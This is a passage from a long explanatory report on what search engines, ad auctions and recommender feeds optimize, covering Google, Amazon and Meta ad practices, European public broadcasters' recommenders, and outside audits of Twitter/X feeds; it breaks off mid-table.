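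He didn't find that Google had carried out such a plan. He wrote that Google had hired thousands of skilled engineers, kept innovating and built the best search engine in the industry. The study counters the common argument that users are safe because bad results would cost Google money. If they wouldn't, the quality of the results depends more on what Google's managers choose to care about, and a sincere mission could affect it.

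Worse search results can even increase a search engine's revenue. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in a test of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor results. Those users made over 10% more queries each, because they had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%, because the ads had become more useful by comparison. Brin and Page had described the same problem in their airline example. In an A/B test that used queries or revenue to decide what to launch, the bug would have counted as an improvement. Kohavi and colleagues recommended measuring how often people come back to the search engine and treating extra queries within a single visit as a bad sign.

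In emails from February 2019 that became trial exhibits, Ben Gomes, then Google's head of search, objected to pressure from the ads side of the company to increase the number of queries. He pointed out that Google could easily get more queries by harming users, for example by turning off spelling correction. He also worried that his team was getting too involved with ads. The emails show that at least one senior person defended something like the mission against a revenue target, but they don't show whether he succeeded. Google maintains that its ads business has no influence on organic results.

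### Google's research on showing fewer ads

The strongest evidence on Google's side comes from its own engineers. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, studied how people change their behavior after seeing good or bad ads. They broke search ad revenue down into a product:

revenue = users × tasks per user × queries per task × ads per query × clicks per ad × cost per click

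A short A/B test of a page with more ads will usually show higher revenue because the number of ads per query rises immediately. But people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which Hohnhold and colleagues called ads blindness, so clicks per ad fall over weeks or months.

To measure the learning, researchers showed one group of users a changed set of ads for a long period while a comparison group saw the usual ones. Both groups then saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what people had learned.

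Suppose Google shows 10% more ads and people eventually click on each ad 12% less often. If nothing else changes, revenue rises by 10% at first, so a company that looked only at the first week would keep the change. Once clicks fall, revenue drops to 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of its original level, a loss of about 3%.

Hohnhold and colleagues found that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on, including the pages those ads linked to, drove the learning. They used the results to predict long-term effects from short tests. Google then gave ad quality more influence in its auction and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

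Google's decision to halve the ads doesn't pass the trade-off test, which requires a case where the company gave something up. By the engineers' account, such a cut could leave long-term revenue unchanged or even raise it. The decision does count against the view that Google wanted as much ad revenue as possible that quarter, which would have predicted the opposite. It therefore supports a narrower claim, that Google was optimizing revenue over a longer period than its critics assumed.

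Bad ads cost Google money because people who get them click on fewer ads, but people who get bad organic results may click on more ads, as they did on Bing. A company guided by this equation therefore has a clear financial reason to improve its ads and, if it has no serious competitor, a weaker one to improve everything else.

Google publicly stresses its restraint in showing ads. Darshan Kantak, a Google ads executive, wrote in 2020 that over the previous four years about 80% of searches had shown no ads at the top of the page. Many searches have nothing to do with buying, so the average is weak evidence of what people see when they look for insurance or a hotel.

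### What the court ordered and where the appeal stands

In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta barred Google from exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine, its Chrome browser and its AI assistants, but let it keep paying companies to feature them. He refused to make Google sell Chrome. Google must give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on how users interact with results, which would help them improve how they rank results.

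Plaintiffs had also asked for four measures that would have let advertisers see more of the ad system. The US District Court for the District of Columbia granted only the last:

| Proposed measure | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed reports on the searches that triggered an ad | Refused | Advertisers would benefit, but little evidence suggested more competition |
| Bids on exact keywords only | Refused | Google had ended the option over a decade earlier, and automated bidding may have made it unnecessary |
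| Export of all advertising data in real time | Refused | The 2024 ruling had not dealt with such data |
| Disclosure of changes to the auction | Granted in part | Google had hidden its price increases |

Plaintiffs wanted a monthly report on every change. Google objected that this could mean thousands of disclosures a year and might reveal trade secrets. Mehta told the plaintiffs and a new technical committee to work out which changes Google must report, focusing on those Google expects to raise a typical advertiser's price by more than some percentage. Outsiders would learn when Google makes an important change, but not the full formula. The rule covers search text ads but not organic ranking.

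Both sides appealed. The federal and state enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling and also stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google could otherwise use what it gained illegally to "buy tomorrow's defaults" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict thrown out, and its lawyers wrote that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

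Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, so at the start of December the findings stood but were still under appeal. In the trial court, Google was also arguing that enforcers wanted measures beyond Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

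Google lost a separate case about its tools for buying and selling ads on other companies' websites. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) criticizes Judge Leonie Brinkema for declining in September 2026 to make Google sell any of that business. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which had filed a brief supporting a sale. Neither judge had to decide whether Google's organic results serve its users.

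### Amazon's search results

Amazon's mission, to be "Earth's most customer-centric company", is easier to contradict than Google's because it names the group that should come first. Amazon's product search mixes organic results with ads that sellers pay for. The company also sells its own brands in competition with those sellers.

In September 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Most of the case concerns prices and the terms Amazon imposes on sellers, but part concerns search. The FTC alleges that Amazon replaced relevant results with ads and deliberately increased the number of irrelevant ads. One example in the complaint is an ad for buck urine, which hunters use as a scent, among results for water bottles. Amazon's staff called irrelevant ads "defects". According to the complaint, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives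 to accept more defects because the added ad revenue was worth more than the lost sales.

If the evidence at trial supports this allegation, Amazon will have very clearly failed the trade-off test, because its managers would have measured a harm to customers, compared it with income and chosen the income. It is still an allegation, and the FTC's lawyers selected the passages they quoted. Amazon replied in 2023 that the suit was wrong on the facts and the law, and that a victory for the FTC would leave customers with fewer products, higher prices and slower deliveries.

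The FTC also alleges that Amazon favors its own brands over products it knows to be better. Before the suit, *Amazon Puts Its Own "Brands" First Above Better-Rated Products* (Jeffries and Yin, 2021), an investigation by the news organization The Markup, examined the results of thousands of popular searches. Amazon's own brands and products sold only on Amazon made up about 6% of the products in the sample but held the top position in nearly 20% of searches. Amazon answered that it doesn't favor its brands in search and that many of these listings were merchandising placements rather than search results, though customers would have had trouble telling the two apart on the page.

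Amazon's brands might rank high because they are cheaper or sell better, rather than because Amazon favors them. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, tried to account for this. They recruited shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded what Amazon showed them, then compared Amazon's brands with products that had similar observable characteristics. Amazon's brands still ranked higher, with an advantage 30% to 60% as large as the one sellers got by paying for an ad.

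This is good evidence about the ranking but weaker evidence about intent. Amazon has data the researchers lacked, such as how often customers return a product, and a ranking trained on that data could favor Amazon's brands even if no one designed it to. The result at least shows that visible prices and ratings don't fully explain why the brands rank high.

In 2024, Judge John Chun let the FTC's main claims against Amazon go forward. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides have since argued over whether to keep the trial's late-March start, after a California judge called the January date for a related state case unrealistic. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reported at the end of November that both sides had made their final pretrial filings and that a non-jury trial was set for March 29, 2027, in Seattle.

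### Amazon's ad auction

A newer suit resembles the Google case. On August 31, 2026, the FTC and 22 states accused Amazon of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion through the way it set ad prices, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. No court has ruled on the accusation.

Amazon (2026) called the suit misguided and said that, after inflation, the average cost of a click on its main type of search ad stayed flat from 2019 through 2024, while the rate at which clicks led to sales rose by 24% between 2021 and 2025. It credits more relevant ads. It argues that advertisers adjust their bids to the results they get, whatever Amazon tells them about how the auction works.

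The sales figure is the best evidence Amazon has offered against the claim that it fills its pages with junk, although the figure comes from the company itself. It counts only people who clicked, so an irrelevant ad that everyone scrolls past doesn't lower it, even if the ad has pushed a better product off the screen. The average price could also stay flat despite an overcharge, if prices would otherwise have fallen.

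Amazon is probably right that advertisers judge ads by results. In the shoe example, B could decide that $1.92 per click was still worth paying and never ask why the price had gone up. B would stay in the auction, but that wouldn't show that the price was fair or that Amazon had described the auction honestly.

### Meta's ad formula

Meta publishes the outline of its ad auction. The ad with the highest total value wins:

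total value = bid × estimated action rate + user value

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as buying something. User value is Meta's estimate of the ad's quality, based on signals such as whether people hide it, and it can count against an ad. User value is the part of the formula where an outsider would find the concern for users that Meta's mission suggests.

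The term's effect depends on its size. Suppose an honest shop bids $10 per sale, a fraudster bids $20, and Meta expects 0.2% of viewers to buy from each.

| Ad | Bid × action rate | User value | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest shop | $0.020 | +$0.005 | $0.025 |
| Fraudster, small penalty | $0.040 | −$0.010 | $0.030 |
| Fraudster, larger penalty | $0.040 | −$0.020 | $0.020 |

The fraudster wins with the small penalty but loses to the shop with the larger one. Both outcomes come from the same formula with different numbers, which Meta hasn't published. A fraudster who never ships the goods can also afford high bids, because he keeps nearly all of what the victim pays.

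### Internal estimates of revenue from scam ads

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz, who had earlier reported on the Haugen documents, described a new set of Meta documents in the Reuters article *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*. In late 2024, Meta had projected internally that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud each day, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

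According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems rated the advertiser at least 95% likely to be a fraud. It charged other suspicious advertisers more, which was supposed to deter them. If these estimates are accurate, nine out of ten advertisers rated 90% likely to be frauds are frauds, and all ten could keep buying ads. Meta would also earn extra from those who paid the higher price. Meta needed some cutoff, and a lower one would protect more users but ban more honest businesses. The choice of 95% indicates that Meta was more anxious to avoid banning honest businesses than to avoid letting frauds advertise.

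According to another document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 was not supposed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Few companies are known to have set so exact a limit on what protecting users may cost. The limit affected which advertisers got into the auction, so no reader could have inferred it from the auction formula.

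Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view of how the company deals with fraud. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, but didn't give a corrected figure. He denied that the 0.15% was a hard limit. He also said that users' reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

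Those removals are evidence that Meta was working against scams, and the documents included plans to reduce the share of revenue from scams. The fall in reports is weaker evidence, because people may stop reporting ads if they think nothing will happen. The estimates and the limit come from Meta's staff, which makes them more credible than a critic's guess, but no court has tested them.

The Consumer Federation of America is suing Meta over scam ads and disputes the company's claim to immunity under Section 230 (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that it profited from scam ads and helped create them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026).

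Meta's lawyers argued in one scam-ad suit that its terms of service "do not promise" the "impossible task" of keeping every misleading item away from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). That is surely correct, and nobody could run a large ad business under such a promise. But the dispute over the documents is about how much fraud Meta would tolerate to protect its revenue, and neither the terms nor the mission statement gave users a figure for that.

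## Recommenders built under a different mandate or source of income

Almost every feed and search engine described so far belongs to a company that sells advertising. Such a company's ranking may reward clicks and viewing time because its mission is too vague to rule anything out, because more viewing brings in more ad income, or because clicks are the easiest thing to count. To separate these explanations, a researcher would ideally compare organizations that differ in only one respect.

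| Kind of organization | Examples | Legal duty to serve the public | How income depends on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-funded company | YouTube, Meta | No | More viewing brings in more ad revenue |
| Subscription service | Netflix, Spotify | No | Members pay the same fee however much they use it |
| Public broadcaster | ZDF, BBC, Swedish Radio | Yes | Hardly at all |

Netflix differs from YouTube in its source of income but not in its mandate, although Netflix, like Spotify, also sells some ads. The BBC differs from YouTube in both. Their material also differs, because the BBC commissions its programs while YouTube accepts uploads from almost anyone.

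### ZDF and the German remit

Germany's states define the remit of their public broadcasters in a media treaty. TLM's *Siebter Medienänderungsstaatsvertrag* has the version in force since December 2025. The treaty's section on the remit, MStV's *§ 26 Auftrag*, says broadcasters must serve culture, education, information and advice, and may offer entertainment that suits a public service. The full range of this content should be noticeable at the first level of their own portals, in practice the start page.

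That is close to an instruction about ranking. A start page filled with crime dramas would fall short of it no matter how many people clicked on them. None of the technology companies' missions rules out anything that specific. But the treaty doesn't set a share for each kind of program, and the section gives individuals no rights, so a viewer couldn't sue under it over a bad start page.

The broadcasters' own supervisory councils enforce the mandate. When ZDF, the national television broadcaster, changes its online services, its council asks whether the changes meet society's democratic, social and cultural needs, what they add to the quality of competition between media, and what they cost. The council can ask these questions without learning how much weight the recommender gives to clicks. The current review began in March 2026. D64's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zivilgesellschaftlicher Organisationen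 im Rahmen des Drei-Stufen-Tests* (2026), which civil society groups submitted to the review, calls for personalization that works across broadcasters and recommends that ZDF learn from research on ranking methods that encourage constructive behavior.

ZDF has at least connected the remit to its recommender in writing. Its 2019 plan for online services committed any personalization to "balanced thematic diversity", as bidt's *Public service online offerings and internet-specific design tools* reports. By 2023, automatic recommendations produced half of the viewing that began on the start page, according to Grün (2023), in *Personalization@ZDF*, a set of slides from ZDF's recommender team. The team tracked watch time and reach, and added four measures meant to represent the remit:

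- Coverage is how much of the catalog the system recommends.
- Novelty is how often it recommends niche programs.
- Diversity is how varied the recommendations are.
- Serendipity is how often they fall outside a person's known interests.

These measures are proxies too. ZDF's team acknowledged in *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* (2022) that values are hard to measure directly. In the slides, the team gave no weights for the measures and wrote that their importance varies with the use. One use was a row of new programs that editors at the channel ZDFinfo had previously arranged by hand. ZDF tried a multi-armed bandit there. This method shows some items partly to find out how people respond, then favors those that do well. The team wanted this exploration to widen the range of programs people saw.

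ZDF also found that adding some randomness to its recommendations improved its business metrics. If so, a company that aimed only to increase viewing might have done the same.

### ARD's test with 109,318 users

ARD, the network of German regional broadcasters, has published the most informative experiment. In *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) randomly divided logged-in users of ARD's video service into five groups for two weeks. Three groups got personalized recommendations, each from a different model. The fourth group saw random picks from a fixed list that editors compiled, and the fifth saw random picks from everything available.

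| Recommendations from | Click rate | Average share of a video watched | Coverage | Diversity | From the 2% most popular videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Matrix factorization | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Nearest neighbor | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |

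The nearest-neighbor model, the oldest and simplest of the three, recommends videos whose audiences are similar to those of videos a person has already watched. It did slightly worse than the neural network in tests on past data, but real users watched significantly more of each video it recommended. The differences in click rate among the three models could have been due to chance.

Random choice scored highest on all three public value measures. Few people would argue that random choice best fulfills a broadcaster's legal remit, so these measures make sense only as checks on a system built for another purpose. ARD's three models fit that description, since ARD trained them on what people had watched and calculated coverage and diversity afterwards. The editors' list scored very badly on coverage, partly because the researchers kept it short and didn't update it during the test.

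Hauck and colleagues concluded that the nearest-neighbor model excelled in both engagement and public value. The results for coverage and popularity support this better than those for diversity, where the model scored lowest of all five groups. The difference in diversity between the models was small, and a broadcaster could reasonably accept it in return for wider coverage. But ARD didn't have to choose between engagement and its remit as a whole in this test, so the results are weak evidence of how many clicks it would give up.

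### The BBC's editors and its click rate

The BBC's mission under its Royal Charter is to act in the public interest and serve all audiences with output that informs, educates and entertains. In *Recommenders with values*, written in about 2023, BBC staff explained that they had no established metrics for those values and therefore no clearly defined quantity to optimize. They relied on editors instead.

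Editors first compiled a list of awkward material, such as political, legal or distressing stories, to test a prototype. They scored and commented on its recommendations, and data scientists adjusted the model or added rules to filter out unsuitable items. This continued until the scores reached a threshold. The recommender then had to stay above a quality threshold for several weeks in a row before the public saw it.

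Once the recommender was live, the BBC judged it mainly by click-through rate, the share of recommendations people clicked on. The staff called this approach naïve and were working on better measures.

Two outside assessments of public broadcasters seem to conflict, but the BBC's own account supports both. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend* (2022) found that public broadcasters' legal mandates gave their recommenders different objectives from private firms' recommenders. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which reports on a 2020 workshop with researchers and platform staff, found that engagement dominated recommenders whatever the business model, including at the BBC. By the BBC's account, its mandate affected which recommenders it would launch, and it then measured their success by clicks.

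Optimizing clicks is also less risky at the BBC. Editors have checked everything in its catalog, so a system optimized for clicks can't fill the page with scams or invented news. It can still favor celebrity stories over foreign affairs, or show a distressing story in the wrong place, which is why the editors test combinations as well as single items. An outsider who found the same click objective at the BBC and at a social network should not expect the same results.

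### Swedish Radio's editorial score

Swedish Radio went furthest in putting its mission into the ranking. *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (Zachrison, 2020) describes a system in which editors rate every news story before publication. They rate its importance on a four-step scale from light to extraordinary, choose a short, standard or long life span, and assess how well it meets public service values, such as reporting on location, covering neglected communities and including the people affected.

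The system turns the ratings into a score that sets the story's position in the app and on the website, and the score falls from publication onward. A major story might start with 25 points and lead the list, then drop below a newer, average story a couple of hours later. Zachrison didn't list clicks among the inputs.

A listener who knew the broadcaster's vision, "More voices and more powerful stories for greater understanding", could have guessed quite a lot about this ranking. Its weak point was that editors rated most stories as standard, which left little to sort by except freshness.

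The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024) reported that, in an analysis of 32,600 clips, stories rated high on both news value and public service values had 30–40% more listening. This does not establish that Swedish Radio's values and its audience figures agree, because the ratings also determine which stories appear first, and people listen more to whatever is at the top. Important news would attract listeners wherever it appeared. Only a test that randomly varied the stories' positions could separate these effects.

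The ratings also changed the journalism. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), based on fieldwork at Swedish Radio between 2018 and 2023, found that the system's main effects came from its rating categories rather than its sorting. Reporters spent less time at their desks and produced more audio that conveyed a place. An earlier study, *Managing Public Service*, found that the project also generated data about journalists' work for managers. Reporters put effort into what their employer measured, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict, and the employer was measuring something close to its mission.

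A broadcaster willing to pay for ratings still has to decide what to rate. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) describes how "diversity" leads to different targets under different theories of democracy. On a liberal view, recommendations should follow each person's interests and so differ widely between people. On a deliberative view, people should see much the same issues, with opposing views represented equally and little emotion. A critical view favors strong emotion and gives the most space to underrepresented voices. Swedish Radio's editors gave credit for reporting that "conveys strong emotions", which a deliberative system would probably mark down. A system built on any of these views could claim to fulfill a legal duty to be diverse.

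### Subscriptions and retention

Netflix's early recommender predicted how many stars a member would give a film. Partnership on AI recounts that it was hard to get people to rate everything they watched or read, and that recommender designers turned to signals such as clicks and purchases. Hauck and colleagues describe Netflix's system as maximizing engagement and customer retention. *Recommenders with values* reports that researchers at Spotify developed a metric for how long it takes until a user goes a full week without activity.

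That metric can give a different result from time spent. Suppose a music service tests a change that raises listening from 60 to 70 minutes a day but shortens the average time to a person's first silent week from 40 weeks to 30. A two-week A/B test that measured minutes would show a gain of a sixth. But by their first silent week, people would have listened for an average of 245 hours instead of 280, and they may well cancel sooner.

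The model by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that a subscription fee could protect users from unwanted content. In their example, people get five useful items per session, and a free service can add up to five unwanted ones before they stop visiting. If a subscription costs them the equivalent of two useful items per session, they will tolerate only three unwanted ones. The service also earns nothing extra from those three, since the fee stays the same. This protection depends on people canceling once a service is no longer worth the price, which many forget to do.

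The difference from ad-funded companies is smaller in practice. TikTok's engineers also named retention as a goal, and Kuaishou reported how often people returned over seven days. A cancellation comes months after the recommendations that contributed to it, so a subscription service needs a quicker signal to train on, and clicks and viewing time are the obvious choices. BBC staff thought retention would be a better measure than clicks but still expected it to show only part of what their recommendations did.

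### Ad-funded companies that accepted less engagement

YouTube seems the clearest example of a company giving up some engagement for another goal, since it accepted a small loss of watch time when it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos. Even if the loss was brief, this is evidence that advertising income doesn't force a company to maximize watch time.

Meta has allowed a more direct experiment. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a study in which outside researchers and Meta employees spent several months making Facebook's ranking respond to feedback from users who had agreed to take part. Such a study can show whether feedback improves a feed for people who want to give it. These people are unusual, since companies at the Partnership on AI workshop said only one or two percent of their users ever adjust a control. An experiment on volunteers also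 costs Meta very little, so it is weak evidence of what the company would accept across its whole feed.

### Mandate, income or measurability

The best explanation for what these systems are trained on is that developers choose what they can measure. ARD and the BBC don't depend on online ads, but ARD trained its models on viewing data and the BBC judged its live systems by clicks. If advertising were the main reason for optimizing engagement, public broadcasters would probably have been the first to stop.

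Public broadcasters have another reason to want engagement, because they can't serve people who don't use them. The BBC has to offer something to everyone who might pay its license fee, and it competes with Netflix for their viewing time. So even a broadcaster that takes its mandate seriously may have reasons besides convenience to measure clicks.

The mandate better explains what broadcasters check besides engagement and who can stop a launch. Ad-funded companies also use other signals, such as YouTube's satisfaction surveys, so a list of public value metrics doesn't prove much by itself. The BBC's editorial threshold is stronger evidence, because a recommender that people liked could still fail it. Someone who had read the German treaty would have guessed that ZDF measured diversity, but the treaty wouldn't have helped them guess how much weight ZDF gave it.

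The source of income is the hardest of the three to judge. It plausibly makes retention more important to Netflix than to YouTube, but comparing them would require knowing how much weight each target has in their rankings, which neither company has published.

How much an organization will spend also affects what it can measure. Swedish Radio could rate its stories by hand because it produces only hundreds a day, but hand rating would be impossible at X's scale. Language models may make such ratings less expensive. Yepnews describes a system in which European public newsrooms use a language model to find stories that offer in-depth analysis or amplify voices people rarely hear. Editors still choose what to do with its suggestions, and they would need to check whether the stories it labels in-depth meet their own standard.

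The evidence in this section covers four broadcasters in three wealthy European countries and, briefly, two subscription services. *Diversity of What?* (2024) notes that few organizations have built a recommender that reflects diversity as a public value. The organizations that publish their work are probably those most interested in the problem. Except for the fieldwork at Swedish Radio, most of the detailed evidence comes from the broadcasters' own staff, who have to justify public funding and have as much reason as any company to report the tests that went well.

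## What audits and experiments by outsiders can show

An audit, a systematic test by someone who did not build the system, doesn't depend on which results a company or broadcaster chooses to publish. But most auditors can't see a feed's weights or its maker's experiment records, so they have to infer what the feed optimizes from the posts that people see.

### Inferring weights from a ranking

In the example used to compare X's weights, the model predicted a 10% chance that a user would like post A and a 1% chance that they would reply to it. For post B it predicted 4% and 3%. If w(like) and w(reply) are the weights, B ranks first when

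0.04 w(like) + 0.03 w(reply) > 0.10 w(like) + 0.01 w(reply)

which simplifies to w(reply) > 3 w(like). An auditor who sees B above A learns that a reply has more than three times the weight of a like, and nothing else. That fits both Twitter's revised 2023 formula, in which a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, and X's August 2026 formula, in which it had ten times.

Comparing more pairs narrows the range. Suppose the auditor finds post C, with a 4% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply, and the feed places it below A. The same algebra gives w(reply) < 12 w(like). The ratio is then between 3 and 12, which rules out the 2023 formula but not the 2026 formula. With enough pairs, an auditor could estimate the ratio closely.

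This method works only if the auditor knows the model's predictions, which X doesn't publish. The auditor can see how many likes and replies a post has received, but not how likely this user is to add another. If the user often argues with B's author, the model might predict a 10% chance of a reply instead of 3%. B would then score 0.14 against A's 0.11 even with equal weights. An auditor who assumed 3% would wrongly conclude that replies counted for more than three times as much as likes.

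Predictions the auditor hasn't thought of cause the same mistake. If the user is half a percentage point more likely to copy B's link than A's, that alone adds 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 to B's score. With a like worth 0.5, B would come first even if replies had no weight.

For these reasons, auditors rarely try to recover weights. They usually compare a feed with some alternative and measure which kinds of posts the feed promotes.

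### Posts and choices an auditor can't see

An auditor sees only the posts that ranked highest, not the other candidates they were compared with. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that Twitter's users write about 400 million new posts a day, of which each person reads a few hundred. If someone's feed contains nothing about local politics, the ranking may have scored such posts low, but the stages before ranking may also have passed none on, or nobody may have written any.

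A platform runs more than one recommender. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, point out that YouTube's homepage, search, autoplay, Shorts and the suggestions next to a video are separate technical products, so a finding about one may not apply to the others. They also say that TikTok first shows a new video to a few people to find out how they react. Those people may get the video because TikTok knows too little about it, rather than because it expects them to enjoy it.

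The effects of users' choices are even harder to separate from those of the algorithm. Many people suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to increasingly extreme channels. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies found viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions or links on other sites. An auditor who looked only at what people watched would have attributed all of those views to the recommender.

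### Scripted accounts

Researchers can keep human choices out of an audit by using sock-puppet accounts, which follow a script. They might open twenty new accounts on a video app and program ten to linger on dog videos and the other ten to scroll past everything at the same speed. If only the ten lingering accounts end up with feeds full of dog videos, the lingering must have caused it, because the accounts differed in nothing else.

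This method works well for finding out which actions a system responds to. Before X published its code, it could have shown whether dwell affected the feed. But a system that responds to pauses isn't necessarily optimized to produce them. It may use pauses to predict what someone will like or reply to, then rank posts only by predicted likes and replies. The script can't show whether pauses are an input to the predictions or a term in the score.

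Scripted accounts also don't behave much like people. An account that watches every sad video to the end may get a very sad feed. That would show what the app does for a person with that habit, but not how many people have it. To find that out, researchers need real users' feeds.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users to donate data from their feeds. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them and covered the page while it did so. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, as a baseline that reflected the person's own choices about whom to follow.

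Participants then rated all of these tweets, about twenty each, in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own and, for political tweets, the slant and any hostility toward the other side. For every tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological ones.

| Measure | Difference, in standard deviations |
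|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward an opposing political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones from accounts they followed. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on the site. Time spent and stated preferences therefore roughly agreed for tweets in general but conflicted for political tweets, and this kind of conflict is what worried Kleinberg and colleagues.

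Users reported more happiness with Twitter's algorithm, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because companies keep the changes that bring users back. An outsider who predicted users' moods from Twitter's commercial interests would have been mostly wrong.

The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of the twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Twitter's mission was to serve the public conversation, and leaving out one side seems a poor way to do that, even if every user asked for it.

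This third feed drew on only twenty tweets, about half of which the algorithm had chosen for engagement. People might welcome polite posts from opponents if the pool included any. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the researchers saw each feed at only one moment.

### Values and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for a cause. In September and October 2024, they collected feeds donated by 715 US users of X and asked the users what mattered to them, using a standard list of 19 human values such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. A language model identified the values expressed in each post. The researchers then measured which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You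 feed.

The researchers compared each person's values with those in the posts, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order of importance) to 1 (same order). The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted were slightly opposed to theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study Republicans had a very small positive correlation.

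Replies may explain this. The posts people liked and reposted mostly matched their values, but the posts Democrats replied to, on average, did not. Epstein and colleagues point out that X gave replies heavy weight, so arguing with a post could have led X to show the user more posts like it.

For example, a hypothetical user has a 10% chance of liking a post they agree with and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. They would never like one post they find outrageous, but have a 1% chance of replying to it.

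| Weights | Post the user agrees with | Post that outrages the user |
|---|---|---|
| Like 0.5, reply 13.5 (revised 2023 formula) | 0.077 | 0.135 |
| Like 0.5, reply 5 (August 2026) | 0.060 | 0.050 |

The outrageous post scores higher than the competing post under the older weights and slightly lower under the newer ones. Nobody at the company asked for the older weights to favor outrage. If replies did cause the mismatch that the researchers found in 2024, that mismatch may have shrunk since.

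The evidence on replies is limited, however. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from only 149 people on posts with identified values. They report that replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. They call the explanation consistent with their data and leave it to future work to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

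Donated feeds can show what an algorithm selects, but measuring how that selection affects people requires an experiment. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran one for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They didn't need X's help because X let users switch between For You and a chronological feed. The survey company YouGov recruited active US users in summer 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

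In this experiment, turning on For You shifted opinions in a conservative direction among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also gave more priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They didn't become more Republican or come to dislike the other party more.

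Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the 3,759 people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to For You began following more conservative activists. This likely explains the difference, because those activists' posts would keep appearing after a switch back to the chronological feed. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, that people who had chosen a chronological feed differed in personality from people who had kept the default.

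Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds:

| | Chronological feed | For You |
|---|---|---|
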